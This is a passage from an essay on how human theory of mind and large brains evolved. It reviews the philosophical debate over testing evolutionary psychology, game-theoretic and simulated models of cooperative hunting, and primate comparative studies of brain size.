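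Lewontin is surely right that nobody will ever measure whether early *Homo* who were better at reading minds had more children. But the theories also have implications about dates, diets and other species, which we can check against evidence. That evidence can show that some theories are much worse than others, even if we can't prove any of them.

### The matching problem

Evolutionary psychologists explain how people think and behave today by mental mechanisms that natural selection built in our ancestors. The philosopher Subrena Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, argues that they cannot establish this connection between past and present. They would have to show that a mechanism in living people corresponds to one that selection favoured in the past, descends from it, and has kept the same function. She calls this the matching problem. In ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary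 Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), she adds that a resemblance between past and present minds would not be enough, because similar experiences can produce similar minds without any inherited mechanism.

Maung (2024) explains in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* that the vertebrate heart meets these conditions. Fossils show that ancient vertebrates had hearts like those of living ones. Many groups descended from those ancestors have hearts that pump by contracting, and models indicate which kinds of contraction move blood efficiently. Each method provides less evidence about minds. Brain tissue rots, and a cast of the skull's interior preserves only the outer surface of the brain. Social behaviour differs greatly among living apes, and even among communities of one species. To calculate whether a way of thinking was beneficial, researchers would need details of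 ancient life that nobody has.

The anthropologist Edward Hagen, replying to Smith in ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?*, accepts her conditions but thinks researchers can sometimes meet them. He uses her own example, the eye-blink reflex. Smith finds it highly plausible that selection favoured the reflex because it protects the eye, partly because birds and all groups of mammals have it. Researchers can therefore use traits that related species share to infer what their common ancestor had. By the same reasoning, if chimpanzees and humans both keep track of what a rival can see, their common ancestor probably did too.

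This works only for abilities that we share with other species, and Hagen concedes that explanations of abilities found only in humans are harder to test. Genetic evidence may eventually help. Rare mutations in a gene called *FOXP2* disrupt language, and stretches of DNA that regulate this gene changed unusually fast in the human lineage. But the gene has several effects, so selection may have acted on it for reasons unrelated to language, and Hagen calls such evidence suggestive at best. This limit is a serious problem for explanations of mind-modelling. Comparison with apes can help explain how we track what others see, but it is much less useful for explaining our full understanding of false belief, which Call and Tomasello thought chimpanzees probably lacked and which accounts for much of the difference between us and them.

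People may also learn part of the ability in the way they learn to read. Hagen imagines a world in which everyone reads and nobody remembers a time when people did not. A psychologist there would find a complex, useful and universal skill, and would wrongly conclude that selection had produced it. Bender, Straffon and colleagues (2023), in *The Dual Role of Culture for Reconstructing Early Sapiens Cognition*, argue that theory of mind probably develops only in children who grow up among other people, and that culture affects how it develops. Being able to talk about mental states seems essential for understanding them. To find out what early *Homo sapiens* could do, they propose comparing many cultures to separate what all people share from what particular traditions add. That comparison helps, but a skill that all people share may still be learned, as reading is in Hagen's example.

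Smith's critics also say that her standard is too strict. The biologist Jerry Coyne thinks that a lot of evolutionary psychology is untestable storytelling, but he objects in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020) that by her standard we could not trust any family tree of species without a complete fossil record. Like Hagen, he says that biologists look for the best available explanation and gain confidence in it as its predictions succeed.

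Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, defend evolutionary psychology differently. They say evolutionary psychologists mainly want to know how the mind works now, and use ideas about evolutionary function to decide what to look for. They therefore call the lack of evidence about extinct hominins a "red herring". This may be a good defence of the field, but it doesn't help explain why human intelligence evolved, which is a question about the past.

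In the most recent reply, *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (2026), Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues describe three hypotheses from their own field that evidence has refuted, including the idea that male homosexuality evolved because gay men help their relatives raise children. These cases show that the field's hypotheses can fail, but Smith's problem is about what we learn when a hypothesis passes its test. Evolutionary psychologists often test a proposed preference by looking for it in many cultures. Several philosophers, whose objections appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, argue that such a test can show that people share the preference but not that selection produced it.

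### What a good story can do

The philosophers Currie and Sterelny agree in *In defence of story-telling* that stories about the past can be seductive, but they think historical science needs them. They call speculation idle when it leads to no further inquiry, and productive when it helps researchers find evidence they would not otherwise have looked for. In one of their examples, researchers guessed at the muscles of a sauropod, a huge long-necked dinosaur, and built a computer simulation of the animal to predict how it walked. Fossil footprints confirmed the prediction.

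Currie and Sterelny also argue that a good story has to fit far more facts than its critics suppose. In an account of how life returned to the volcanic island of Krakatoa after the 1883 eruption, plant-eaters cannot arrive before plants. Each early arrival must also have lived in the region, been able to cross the sea, and been able to survive on the island as it was then. Similarly, any account of human evolution has to fit the evidence that teeth and jaws began to shrink a little over two million years ago, at about the same time as brains began to grow. This requirement excludes few of the nine theories, since several include a change of diet at about that time.

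An explanation that specifies an order of events is easier to refute. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis proposed that early humans punished cheats only when enough others nearby were willing to join in. Currie and Sterelny reply that this requires people to signal their willingness, understand one another's signals and act together. Those skills probably evolved only in groups that already cooperated much more than apes do, so this kind of punishment came too late to explain how such cooperation began. Bingham's theory, in which several people attack a cheat from a distance, has the same problem unless people could join an attack with very little signalling.

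### A sample of one

Human-level intelligence arose once, so explanations of it cannot be tested the way a drug is, by trying it on many patients. Nobody can assemble a hundred lineages that took up hunting, or a hundred that lived among clever rivals, and count how many became as intelligent as people. Neanderthals do not solve this problem. Bender and colleagues list Neanderthal fire-making, glue and work with fibres as signs that Neanderthals and our own species started from a shared level of ability. If both species inherited that level from a common ancestor, they are not independent cases.

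In *Narratives, mechanisms and progress in historical science*, Currie distinguishes simple explanations of single events from complex ones. A simple explanation treats the event as an instance of a regularity, while a complex one gives a detailed chain of causes without relying on a regularity. Dunbar's social brain hypothesis is close to the simple type, because it explains human brains as part of a pattern across monkeys and apes. Researchers can check such a pattern in other species, but it may not explain why humans went so much further. Alexander's model tries to explain that with a chain of causes, and each link needs separate evidence.

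Flinn, Geary and Ward point out that other animals hunt without having become as intelligent as humans. This is a good objection to the theory that hunting is enough on its own, but a weak one if hunting favours intelligence only in an animal that already has free hands and an ape's brain. A slightly cleverer wolf still cannot make a spear, so it gains less from its cleverness than a slightly cleverer hominin would. Hunting may therefore have led to greater intelligence in hominins even though it did not in other animals.

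*Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* reports that coalitions seem to have major effects on survival and reproduction in dolphins, elephants, lions and orcas, none of which became as intelligent as humans. It attributes the difference to hominins' combination of unusually complex coalitions and unusual freedom from other dangers. That is reasonable, but a defender of the hunting theory could also say that hominins combined hunting with some other unusual condition. The objection that other species share the proposed cause but lack human intelligence therefore counts against every single-cause theory, and does not favour competition with rivals over hunting as the explanation.

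Combining causes has a price. Suppose a theory needs five conditions, each with an 80% chance of having held, independently of the others. The chance that all five held is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. The figure is higher if the conditions tend to produce one another, as Flinn and colleagues believe theirs did. Needing every component makes their model easier to test, as they point out, but it also gives the model more ways to be wrong. And it is always possible to add conditions until only humans meet them. To avoid this, a theorist needs independent evidence that each condition matters, for example from species that meet some of the conditions and not others.

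### Origin, maintenance and present use

Under the philosopher Elliott Sober's historical definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trait is an adaptation for a task only if members of the population have it now because selection favoured it in their ancestors for performing that task. Sea turtles, for example, dig nests with their forelegs, but their forelegs are not adaptations for digging.

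Suppose that mind-modelling began among rivals. In a group of apes several million years ago, some individuals were slightly better at noticing what a high-ranking neighbour could see. They took food when the neighbour was not looking, ate better and left more offspring, and the ability spread. Much later, their descendants began to hunt large animals, and a hunter could use the same ability to work out what an antelope could see and approach it from behind a bush. At that point, the ability was useful for hunting but was not an adaptation for it, because it had spread by helping apes compete with rivals for food.

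Now suppose hunting continued for 50,000 generations, and people who stalked well raised more children. Hunting would help maintain the ability, even in bands where deceiving rivals no longer brought much benefit. It might also extend the ability, for instance by making people better at judging what an animal with eyes on the sides of its head can see. The additions would be adaptations for hunting, although the original ability was not. Today a wildlife photographer may use the whole ability without having more children as a result.

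Anthropologists who accompany living hunters can observe how people model the minds of prey now, but not whether people first used this ability on rivals or, as Moser and colleagues propose, on prey. Evidence about the order has to come from elsewhere. If chimpanzees track what their rivals see, although large game has never been an important part of their diet, that is a reason to think rivals came first. If people have skills that help only with prey, hunting probably contributed later. Different parts of the ability may therefore have evolved for different purposes in different periods.

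### Four tests for the evidence

**Timing.** A cause has to come before its effect, so if luring prey started late, that would count against it as a cause. The oldest surviving spear is unlikely to be the first one made, so a firm early date is more informative than an apparently late start. But coming first is weak evidence by itself, because many things preceded the growth of the brain. Where two changes reinforced each other, the test applies to how the process began.

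**Specificity.** A theory about mind-modelling should predict that ability in particular, not general cleverness. If humans surpassed apes by the same margin in reasoning about objects as in reasoning about minds, the result would not favour rivals over tools as the cause. The theories also predict different social skills. Selection by partners should favour the ability to form joint goals, while selection by prey should favour understanding what animals perceive and want. Smith points out that researchers can describe almost any task broadly or narrowly, and could count "predator evasion" as one problem or dozens. They therefore have to fix the description before they see the results.

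Researchers can test whether group life enlarges brains by comparing species, since the link should appear in other species as well as in humans. Related species inherit many traits from the same ancestors, so ten similar monkey species don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. A link that holds across primates also might not explain what made humans unusual. Comparing individuals within a population comes closer to the evidence Lewontin demanded, but it only tests the link under present conditions.

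Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory. If a result has a 90% chance of occurring under both a hunting theory and a social theory, observing it leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the chances are 90% and 30% respectively, it triples the odds in favour of hunting. Skilful stalking by living hunters is almost as likely under the social theory as under the hunting theory, because people who evolved to outwit rivals could also learn to stalk. The comparison should also include explanations in which the ability brought no advantage of its own, such as Williams's suggestion that advanced thinking was a side effect of selection for children who heeded warnings.

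## Mathematical and simulated models of mind-modelling and coordination

A model can show that a proposed cause would have been enough to produce an effect. If simulated hominins who compete with one another evolve bigger brains, then competition can enlarge brains under the model's assumptions. This doesn't show that competition enlarged human brains, because another cause might also have been enough. We can also use small models to calculate how much an ability benefits its owner, and when it provides no benefit.

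### Guarding the exits

Suppose an animal is resting in a thicket with two exits. When hunters disturb it, it leaves by the left exit 70% of the time and by the right 30%. Each hunter can guard one exit.

An animal leaves by one of two exits, and takes the left one in 70% of hunts. A hunter who guesses intercepts it in 50% of hunts. One who knows its habit always waits on the left and intercepts it in 70%. If he matched the animal by waiting on the left in only 70% of hunts, he would intercept it in 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Two hunters who take one exit each always intercept it, even if they know nothing about its habits.

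| Hunters | Animal goes left 70% of the time | Animal goes left 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One, guessing | 50% | 50% |
| One who knows the habit | 70% | 50% |
| Two, guessing independently | 75% | 75% |
| Two who know the habit and both wait on the left | 70% | 50% |
| Two who take one exit each | 100% | 100% |

Two hunters who know the habit but do not coordinate both wait on the left, so the second adds nothing. They do slightly worse than two hunters who guess.

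Coordination works so well here partly because there are only two exits. Two hunters facing ten exits would need to know which ones the animal prefers. Hunters who work together also have to split the meat, so each gets half an animal per hunt. A lone hunter who knows the animal's habit averages 0.7, so working together is better only if the prey is too big for one man to kill or eat.

If the animal chooses evenly and unpredictably between the exits, knowing its habit doesn't help a lone hunter, who succeeds half the time wherever he waits. Hunting pushes prey toward this unpredictability, because where hunters always wait on the left, the animals that go right survive.

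Achieving the 70% does not require theory of mind either, because a hunter who has kept count of past escapes can do it by behaviour-reading. Theory of mind would help him with an escape he has no record of, such as when the animal goes right because it has seen his companion on the left.

### Whether to join the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, the game on which Tomasello based his account of human cooperation, the mind that matters is the partner's. Suppose two hunters who go after the stag together get 4 each. A hare is worth 1 to anyone who chases it, whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. If the partner joins with probability *p*, going after the stag brings 4*p* on average. That beats the hare only when

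4*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/4

Garg, Deng and Mobbs (2026) explain in *Utilizing social foraging as a framework to study decisions in groups* that the stag hunt game has two stable outcomes, both players hunting the stag or both hunting hares, and that a player's best action is always to match the partner.

Take a partner who joins 20% of the time. A hunter who knows only this should chase hares, and gets 1. If he can tell in advance what she will do on each occasion, he goes after the stag when she will join and after a hare when she won't, and his average rises to

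0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6

If he reads her correctly 80% of the time, he still averages 1.32. But if he is right less than about 57% of the time, he would do better to ignore his impressions and chase hares.

The value of reading a partner's intentions depends on how often she joins the stag hunt. It adds the most, 0.75 per hunt, when she joins a quarter of the time. When she joins 90% of the time, it adds only 0.1, because he should nearly always go after the stag anyway. The skill is most valuable among unreliable partners, and a band with firm customs about who hunts with whom needs it less. If she can tell him what she intends and has no reason to lie, he may not need it at all.

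The calculation treats her choice as settled before he makes his. In a real hunt, she is also trying to predict his choice. She will join if she expects him to join, and whether he joins depends on what he expects her to do.

### Thinking about what the other thinks

In the 1990s, the economists Stahl, Wilson and Nagel developed the level-k model, which divides reasoning about other players into levels. A level-0 player does not consider the other player's reasoning. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

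Suppose an animal can leave a thicket by only two exits, left or right, and a hunter must choose which one to watch. A level-0 animal bolts left without thinking about the hunter. A level-1 hunter waits on the left, so a level-2 animal goes right, where a level-3 hunter waits for it. A level-4 animal goes left again, as the level-0 animal did, and a level-5 hunter stands in the same place as a level-1 hunter. The level-3 hunter misses the level-0 animal because he has overestimated it. Deeper reasoning helps only if it is one step ahead of the opponent's, so players need to estimate how deeply the other is reasoning. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) presents a model of this estimation and shows how to detect it in people's choices in sequential games, using data from a stag hunt.

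Shallow reasoners can survive because reasoning more deeply about other minds often brings no benefit. Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, found that under plausible conditions they coexist with deeper reasoners.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) give the most detailed account of when deeper mind-modelling helps, in *Theory of Mind*. They simulated five types of player, from level 0 to level 4, who learn about each other over hundreds of rounds. The level-0 player tracks how often the opponent makes each choice, which is behaviour-reading. The level-1 player tries to work out what a level-0 opponent has come to believe. Players at level 2 and above assume that the opponent is less sophisticated than they are, and have to find out by how much.

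One of the two games was hide-and-seek, which has the same structure as the thicket. The deeper reasoner won every pairing, and level-0 players were almost always wrong about what a level-1 opponent would do next. But the margin of victory shrank as the gap in reasoning depth grew. Deeper reasoners have more possibilities to weigh, which makes their predictions less accurate.

The other was a coordination game, in which both players want to do the same thing but disagree about which, like two hunters who want to hunt together but prefer different valleys. Pairs of level-0 players and pairs of level-1 players failed to coordinate. Players of different levels did well together, and the lower-level player lost nothing by having a higher-level partner. Players gained nothing by going beyond level 2.

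Devaine and colleagues then let the types reproduce in proportion to their winnings. When all encounters were competitive, the deepest type took over. When enough of them were cooperative, the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2. Level 0 died out except where players met only once. The researchers also added players who repeated whatever had worked before, and these lasted only when the games were short.

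People seem to resemble the mixed population. Devaine and colleagues cite experiments in which about 20% of players reasoned at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, with fewer at each higher level. This fits a past with plenty of cooperation, as in Tomasello's theory. Pure rivalry of the kind Humphrey compared to chess should have led people to reason at higher levels.

That inference is weak, though, because the simulations left out the effort of thinking, which rises quickly with depth. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, an agent that reasons to depth *k* about *M* possible kinds of opponent has to solve *M*ᵏ decision problems. With five kinds of opponent, that is 25 problems at depth 2 and 625 at depth 4. The benefits levelled off in the same simulations, because a sceptical level-2 trader blocked most deception and left a level-3 opponent with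 little to gain. So people might also stop at two levels after a history of pure rivalry, if the effort of each further level outweighs its benefit.

Deep reasoning can also do harm. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, agents who reasoned three steps deep came to suspect that even random behaviour was a sophisticated opponent's trick. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) uses a game in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passes, which lets the pot grow. A first player who reasons perfectly back from the last turn takes the money at once, so both players miss the larger sums. Limited reasoning evolved and flourished, provided that players sometimes made mistakes and the later gains were tempting enough.

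People also seem to reason recursively only against opponents they believe have minds. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had volunteers play against programs that modelled their beliefs. Volunteers who thought they were playing another person beat the programs, but those who thought they were gambling in a casino lost.

### Evolving networks that cooperate and cheat

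The designers of these simulations built in the levels of reasoning, so the results do not show that a brain would evolve them. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let the brains evolve. Each of 50 simulated individuals used a small neural network (a set of linked computing units) to decide whether to cooperate with a partner or cheat. Mutations could add or remove units, up to ten for computation and ten for memory, and every unit slightly lowered its owner's fitness. Each individual played every other repeatedly, and those with higher scores were more likely to reproduce. McNally and colleagues ran the simulation ten times for each of two games, with 50,000 generations per run.

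| What the two players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both cheat | 2 each | 1 each |
| One cheats, one cooperates | 7 for the cheat, 1 for the cooperator | 8 for the cheat, 2 for the cooperator |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by cheating. The snowdrift game is more like a joint hunt that one person can manage alone if necessary. Both players benefit even if only one does the work, so a player whose partner does nothing is still better off doing it.

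The networks evolved familiar strategies, such as copying the partner's last move, repeating any move that had scored well, or cooperating at first to cheat later. Selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was rising above the level expected among players who meet only once. When cooperation became common, individuals who always cooperated could spread without any memory. Cheats then exploited them and cooperation collapsed. This agrees with the stag hunt calculation, in which telling partners apart helps most when many of them are unreliable.

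McNally and colleagues also found an arms race like Humphrey's ratchet. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks grew stronger as more players based their moves on their partners' moves. The same happened in the prisoner's dilemma once cooperation was common. However, average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell as networks grew, so more intelligence did not bring more cooperation overall.

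These simulated creatures do nothing except play one social game, so only social life could have favoured larger networks. The model shows that dealing with possible cheats is enough to select for memory and computation, given the fitness penalty McNally and colleagues assumed for larger networks. It cannot show whether finding food would have selected for them more strongly. The networks received only the payoffs of the previous round, so the arms race was between creatures that responded to each other's behaviour without modelling each other's minds.

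### What makes a simulated brain grow

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, put food and social life into the same model and asked which mixture would produce a human-sized brain. The model follows a female from birth as she divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills that bring in energy, which she uses to grow further and produce offspring. Natural selection determines how she divides her energy at each age.

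The simulated woman gets her energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. She faces nature alone in ecological challenges and with a partner in cooperative ones. In the other two, she competes either against another individual or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mixture of the four and compared the resulting adult with a real woman. The best match had 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals.

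The 60% is a share of the challenges, though The Scientist's *What made human brains so big* presents it as a share of the increase in brain size. Cooperation does not account for 30% of the growth either. Adding it to the model made brains smaller, because an individual who can rely on her partner's skill can put less energy into her own. With ecological challenges alone, the simulated brain reached the size of a Neanderthal's.

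Competition between individuals did not produce human proportions either. Under some conditions it led to larger brains and smaller bodies than ours. With more competition, opponents became so hard to beat that growth stopped being worthwhile, and individuals reproduced early instead. Humphrey had expected his ratchet to stop when disputes took up too much time, but in this model the limit is energy.

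This result depends on several assumptions. One is that a single general skill covers every task, so a woman who becomes better at digging up roots becomes equally good at outwitting a rival. Another is that partners simply pool their skill and need no extra intelligence to understand one another, divide the work or notice a freeloader. Social theories hold that these tasks are what made cooperation demanding. The psychologist David Geary, who defends Alexander's model, doubted that the calculation captured how hard group life is and called its conclusion "surprising and likely premature".

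The model also counts a lone hunter stalking a kudu as facing an ecological challenge of constant difficulty. The 60% could therefore include a great deal of thinking about the minds of prey, or none if hunters needed to understand only tracks and tools. It is still evidence against companions as the cause of brain growth.

The choice of numerical values is a more serious problem. The model includes quantities that nobody has measured, such as how effectively skill overcomes a challenge. González-Forero and Gardner chose values within a reasonable range that made the model fit human growth when all challenges were ecological. They then kept those values when they added social challenges, which biased the comparison towards ecology. It would be fairer to choose the unmeasured values separately for each mixture of ecological and social challenges.

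Finally, human-sized brains appeared in the model only when a young individual who already had some skill still gained a good deal from acquiring more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have this effect, because there is always more to learn from other people. The anthropologist McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, welcomed the method but noted that the connection to culture is speculative because the model contains no cultural dynamics. He added that some of its predictions are sensitive to details, such as how skill translates into reproductive success, and that there are few data on how fast skills improve with age.

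A later version changed the interpretation. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed the simulated population through time instead of calculating only where evolution would end. In simplified form, the change in brain size at each step is proportional to

*L*₁*s*₁ + *L*₂*s*₂ + *L*₃*s*₃ + …

with one term for each age. Here *s* is the strength of selection for fertility at that age, which the model measures by the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. *L* is the genetic link between brain size and follicles, meaning how far mutations that enlarge the brain also add follicles at that age. No term rewards the brain itself. If every *L* is zero, the brain does not evolve at all. A challenging environment and learning that keeps paying made the link positive at later ages, and the brain grew along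 with fertility.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, describe the human brain in this model as a spandrel in Gould and Lewontin's sense, a by-product of selection for something else. This is less radical than it sounds because the model assumes that everyone has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next and that fertility depends only on follicles, so selection could act directly only on follicles. By that standard, a lion's teeth would also be a by-product if they raised its fertility only by bringing in food. The simulated brain does bring in food, and when González-Forero counted such indirect effects, selection generally favoured larger brains early in the expansion and slightly disfavoured them at the end.

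The later model shows that a brain can grow to human size without any direct reward for being clever. It reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, but often by an unlikely route. *Homo heidelbergensis*, a large-brained species that lived before the Neanderthals, reaches its full brain size much earlier than the fossils indicate. The brain of *Homo habilis*, an early member of the genus, swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000. If the simulated ancestors have small bodies, the brain can shrink away instead of growing. Only 12 of the model's 26 parameters come straight from measurements.

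The model also implies that early hominins got their food mostly by cooperating and later ones mostly alone. This is nearly the reverse of what Tomasello, Whiten and Erdal propose, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the implication seems to conflict with observation. González-Forero says that his approach illustrates why the human brain could have reached its size but "has not established why it did".

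### Hunting together without theory of mind

The brain-size models treat cooperation as pooled skill, so they cannot be used to work out how much thinking a joint hunt requires. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, investigated this by simulating one to three predators chasing a single prey around a square. Each predator learned by reinforcement, starting with random moves and gradually favouring those that led to reward. Each had its own neural network and treated the other predators as part of its surroundings. None had an explicit mechanism for representing what another wanted or believed.

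Predators at least as fast as the prey almost always caught it alone, so cooperation would have gained them little. Slower predators rarely succeeded alone but did much better in groups of two or three. When two slow predators shared the reward, they developed different roles: one chased the prey while the other took a different route and blocked its escape. When only the predator that made the catch was rewarded, both tended to chase the prey.

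Tsutsui and colleagues analysed the networks of the predators that shared rewards and found that the predators' decisions depended largely on distances to the prey. A few handwritten rules based on those distances produced similar hunts. The trained predators also coped with unfamiliar prey. When ten volunteers steered the prey with a joystick, larger groups of predators again caught it more often than smaller groups did.

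The blocker covers the prey's second escape route without modelling what its partner is thinking. But it learned to do this under easy conditions. The predators practised for a million rounds in the same empty square, always had information on everyone's position and speed, and never got tired. Three predators also did about equally well with and without sharing.

In 2011, Cristina Muro and colleagues simulated wolves that each followed two rules. A wolf approached the prey until it reached a safe distance, then moved away from other wolves that were also at that distance. The wolves pursued and encircled the prey without a leader or communication. A hunt that looks coordinated is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind, whether the hunters are wolves, chimpanzees or people. But real hunters may still use theory of mind, even if simple rules could produce the same hunt.

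Simple rules work well when the situation stays the same. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) studied players who face a growing range of games. Some learn each game by playing it repeatedly, while others attribute preferences to their opponents. The researchers argue that attributing preferences lets players adapt efficiently when new situations keep arising. *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* reports simulated tournaments in which agents with theory of mind had a clear advantage when the games varied, while strategies such as copying the partner's last move did very badly.

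Hunting shows how understanding other minds helps in new situations. A man who has only learned where his partner stands when they drive antelope won't know where she will stand when they hunt pigs in a swamp. If he understands what she wants and what she can see, he can work it out the first time. Foragers who pursue many species over varied ground, with different companions from day to day, constantly face such new situations. But rivals and unfamiliar prey also create them, so the advantage does not depend on whether a hunter has to understand a partner, a rival or an animal.

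## Comparisons with other species: brain size and group hunting

The social theory predicts that living primate species with more demanding companions should have larger brains, and the food-based theory predicts the same for species with more demanding diets. Primates are good for testing these predictions because their brains vary so much in size. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien gives brain weights of under 2 grams for a mouse lemur, up to 450 grams for a chimpanzee and 1,300 to 1,400 grams for a human.

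### How biologists compare brains

Most of this range comes from body size, since bigger bodies have bigger brains. Biologists therefore fit a line of the form

log(brain size) = *a* + *b* × log(body size)

and ask how far each species lies above or below it. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, put *b* at 0.56 for primates, so a species with twice the body weight of another should have a brain about 1.5 times as large (2⁰·⁵⁶ ≈ 1.47). Body size accounts for around 80% of the variation in their data, and the theories compete to explain the rest. Judged by what their body size predicts, australopiths had brains about twice the expected size and living humans have brains over five times the expected size, according to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles.

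Shared ancestry makes the comparison harder. Suppose six monkey species have large brains and live in large groups, while six others have small brains and live in small groups. If the first six inherited both traits from one ancestor, and the other six descend from an ancestor that had neither, the traits may have come together only once, by chance. In that case, the twelve species provide about as much evidence of a link between brain size and group size as two species would.

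The usual correction for shared ancestry includes the species' family tree in the calculation. It assumes that brain size drifts at random along each branch, so two species should resemble each other more the longer their ancestors were a single species. The method then discounts the resemblance expected from ancestry alone. A link between brain size and group behavior remains only if the two changed together on many separate branches.

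Grabowski and colleagues object that this method treats adaptation as instantaneous. A monkey whose ancestors recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a fruit-eater's brain. In their own model, the brain moves towards the best size for the species' way of life, and moves faster the further it has to go:

change in brain size = *α* × (best size − present size) + random drift

Average brain size evolves halfway from its current value to its optimum in a time of ln 2/*α*. For the monkeys of Central and South America, Grabowski and colleagues estimate this time at 1.3 million years. For primates as a whole, their best estimate is longer than the 73 million years covered by the family tree, which would mean that most primate brains are still far from their optimum size.

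### From group size to diet, and back to both

In 1992 Dunbar compared 38 primate genera by their neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The ratio rose with average group size but showed no relationship to the share of fruit in the diet. Extending the group-size trend to humans gave a predicted group size of about 150, now known as Dunbar's number.

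DeCasien learned this as an undergraduate and was convinced. As a doctoral student, she noticed that two later studies disagreed about which mating system goes with the largest brains. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species that live in groups of several males and several females, who mate with multiple partners. Both studies presented their results as support for the social brain hypothesis, because each classed the mating system it had linked to the largest brains as the most socially complex. Since opposite results could both be counted as support, neither study strengthened the hypothesis. The two bluebird experiments that Gould and Lewontin criticized had the same problem.

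*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) repeated the comparison with brain sizes for over 140 species, while older studies had used up to 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. After correcting for body size and ancestry, the researchers found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size. They offer two kinds of explanation. Fruit grows in scattered places, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought, in which case fruit-eating selects for a large brain. Fruit also supplies more energy than leaves, which helps to feed a large brain. This second explanation covers only how fruit-eaters can sustain a large brain, so the reason for having one could still be social.

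Grabowski and colleagues collected brain and body sizes for 183 species and had complete information on diet and social life for 128 of them. The best model combined leaf-eating, mating system and group size, and explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not. In many nocturnal primates, females forage separately and one male's range overlaps several of theirs. The clearest social effect was that brain size increased faster in lineages that moved from this arrangement to groups of several males and several females. Over 73 million years, the difference would add up to a brain about three times as large. Switching to eating leaves would shrink the brain by almost half over the same period, but the uncertainty is nearly as large as the estimate.

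In this model, doubling group size reduced brain size by 2.7% over the whole history of primates. This negative effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives, and the best model for monkeys and apes did not include group size. The result therefore supports social theories in general, but not Dunbar's prediction that brain size rises steadily with group size. It fits Byrne and Whiten's version better, because a group with several adult males and females contains rivals and potential allies of both sexes.

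### Why similar data give different answers

Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, investigated the disagreement by running every analysis they could with six popular predictors and 40 species. Six predictors can be combined in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 ways, and each predictor appears in 32 of the combinations. They did this once for the whole brain and once for the neocortex, and counted how often each predictor was statistically significant, meaning that a link at least that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if no real link existed. Three of the predictors gave these results:

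| Predictor | Significant for whole brain | Significant for neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Life span | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |

Researchers will probably conclude that eating fruit matters if they measure whole brains, and that group size matters if they measure the neocortex. The result also depends on which data they use. When Wartel and colleagues updated the diet and group figures in DeCasien's analysis, the link with fruit was no longer significant. When they instead replaced its brain measurements, group size became significant. They also recalculated Dunbar's number, the predicted size of human groups, with more data and a correction for ancestry. They got 22, but the margin of error ran from practically zero to about 310 million, so the data barely constrain the estimate.

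Choosing the neocortex as the measure, on the grounds that Dunbar's hypothesis was originally about it, does not settle the matter. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found nearly the reverse of Wartel's pattern. In their 83 primates, group size and the closeness of social bonds were both associated with larger whole brains, though variety of diet was a more reliable predictor. For the neocortex, their best model included diet and home range size but no social variables, and fruit-eaters had relatively smaller neocortices than leaf-eaters.

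Part of the trouble is that the predictors are correlated. Large groups compete more for food, so they travel further and need larger ranges, and they offer more chances to learn from others. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* therefore calls group size a proxy for many demands. If species with large groups also have large ranges and varied diets, a calculation based on a few dozen species can attribute the effect to any of these, depending on small changes in the data.

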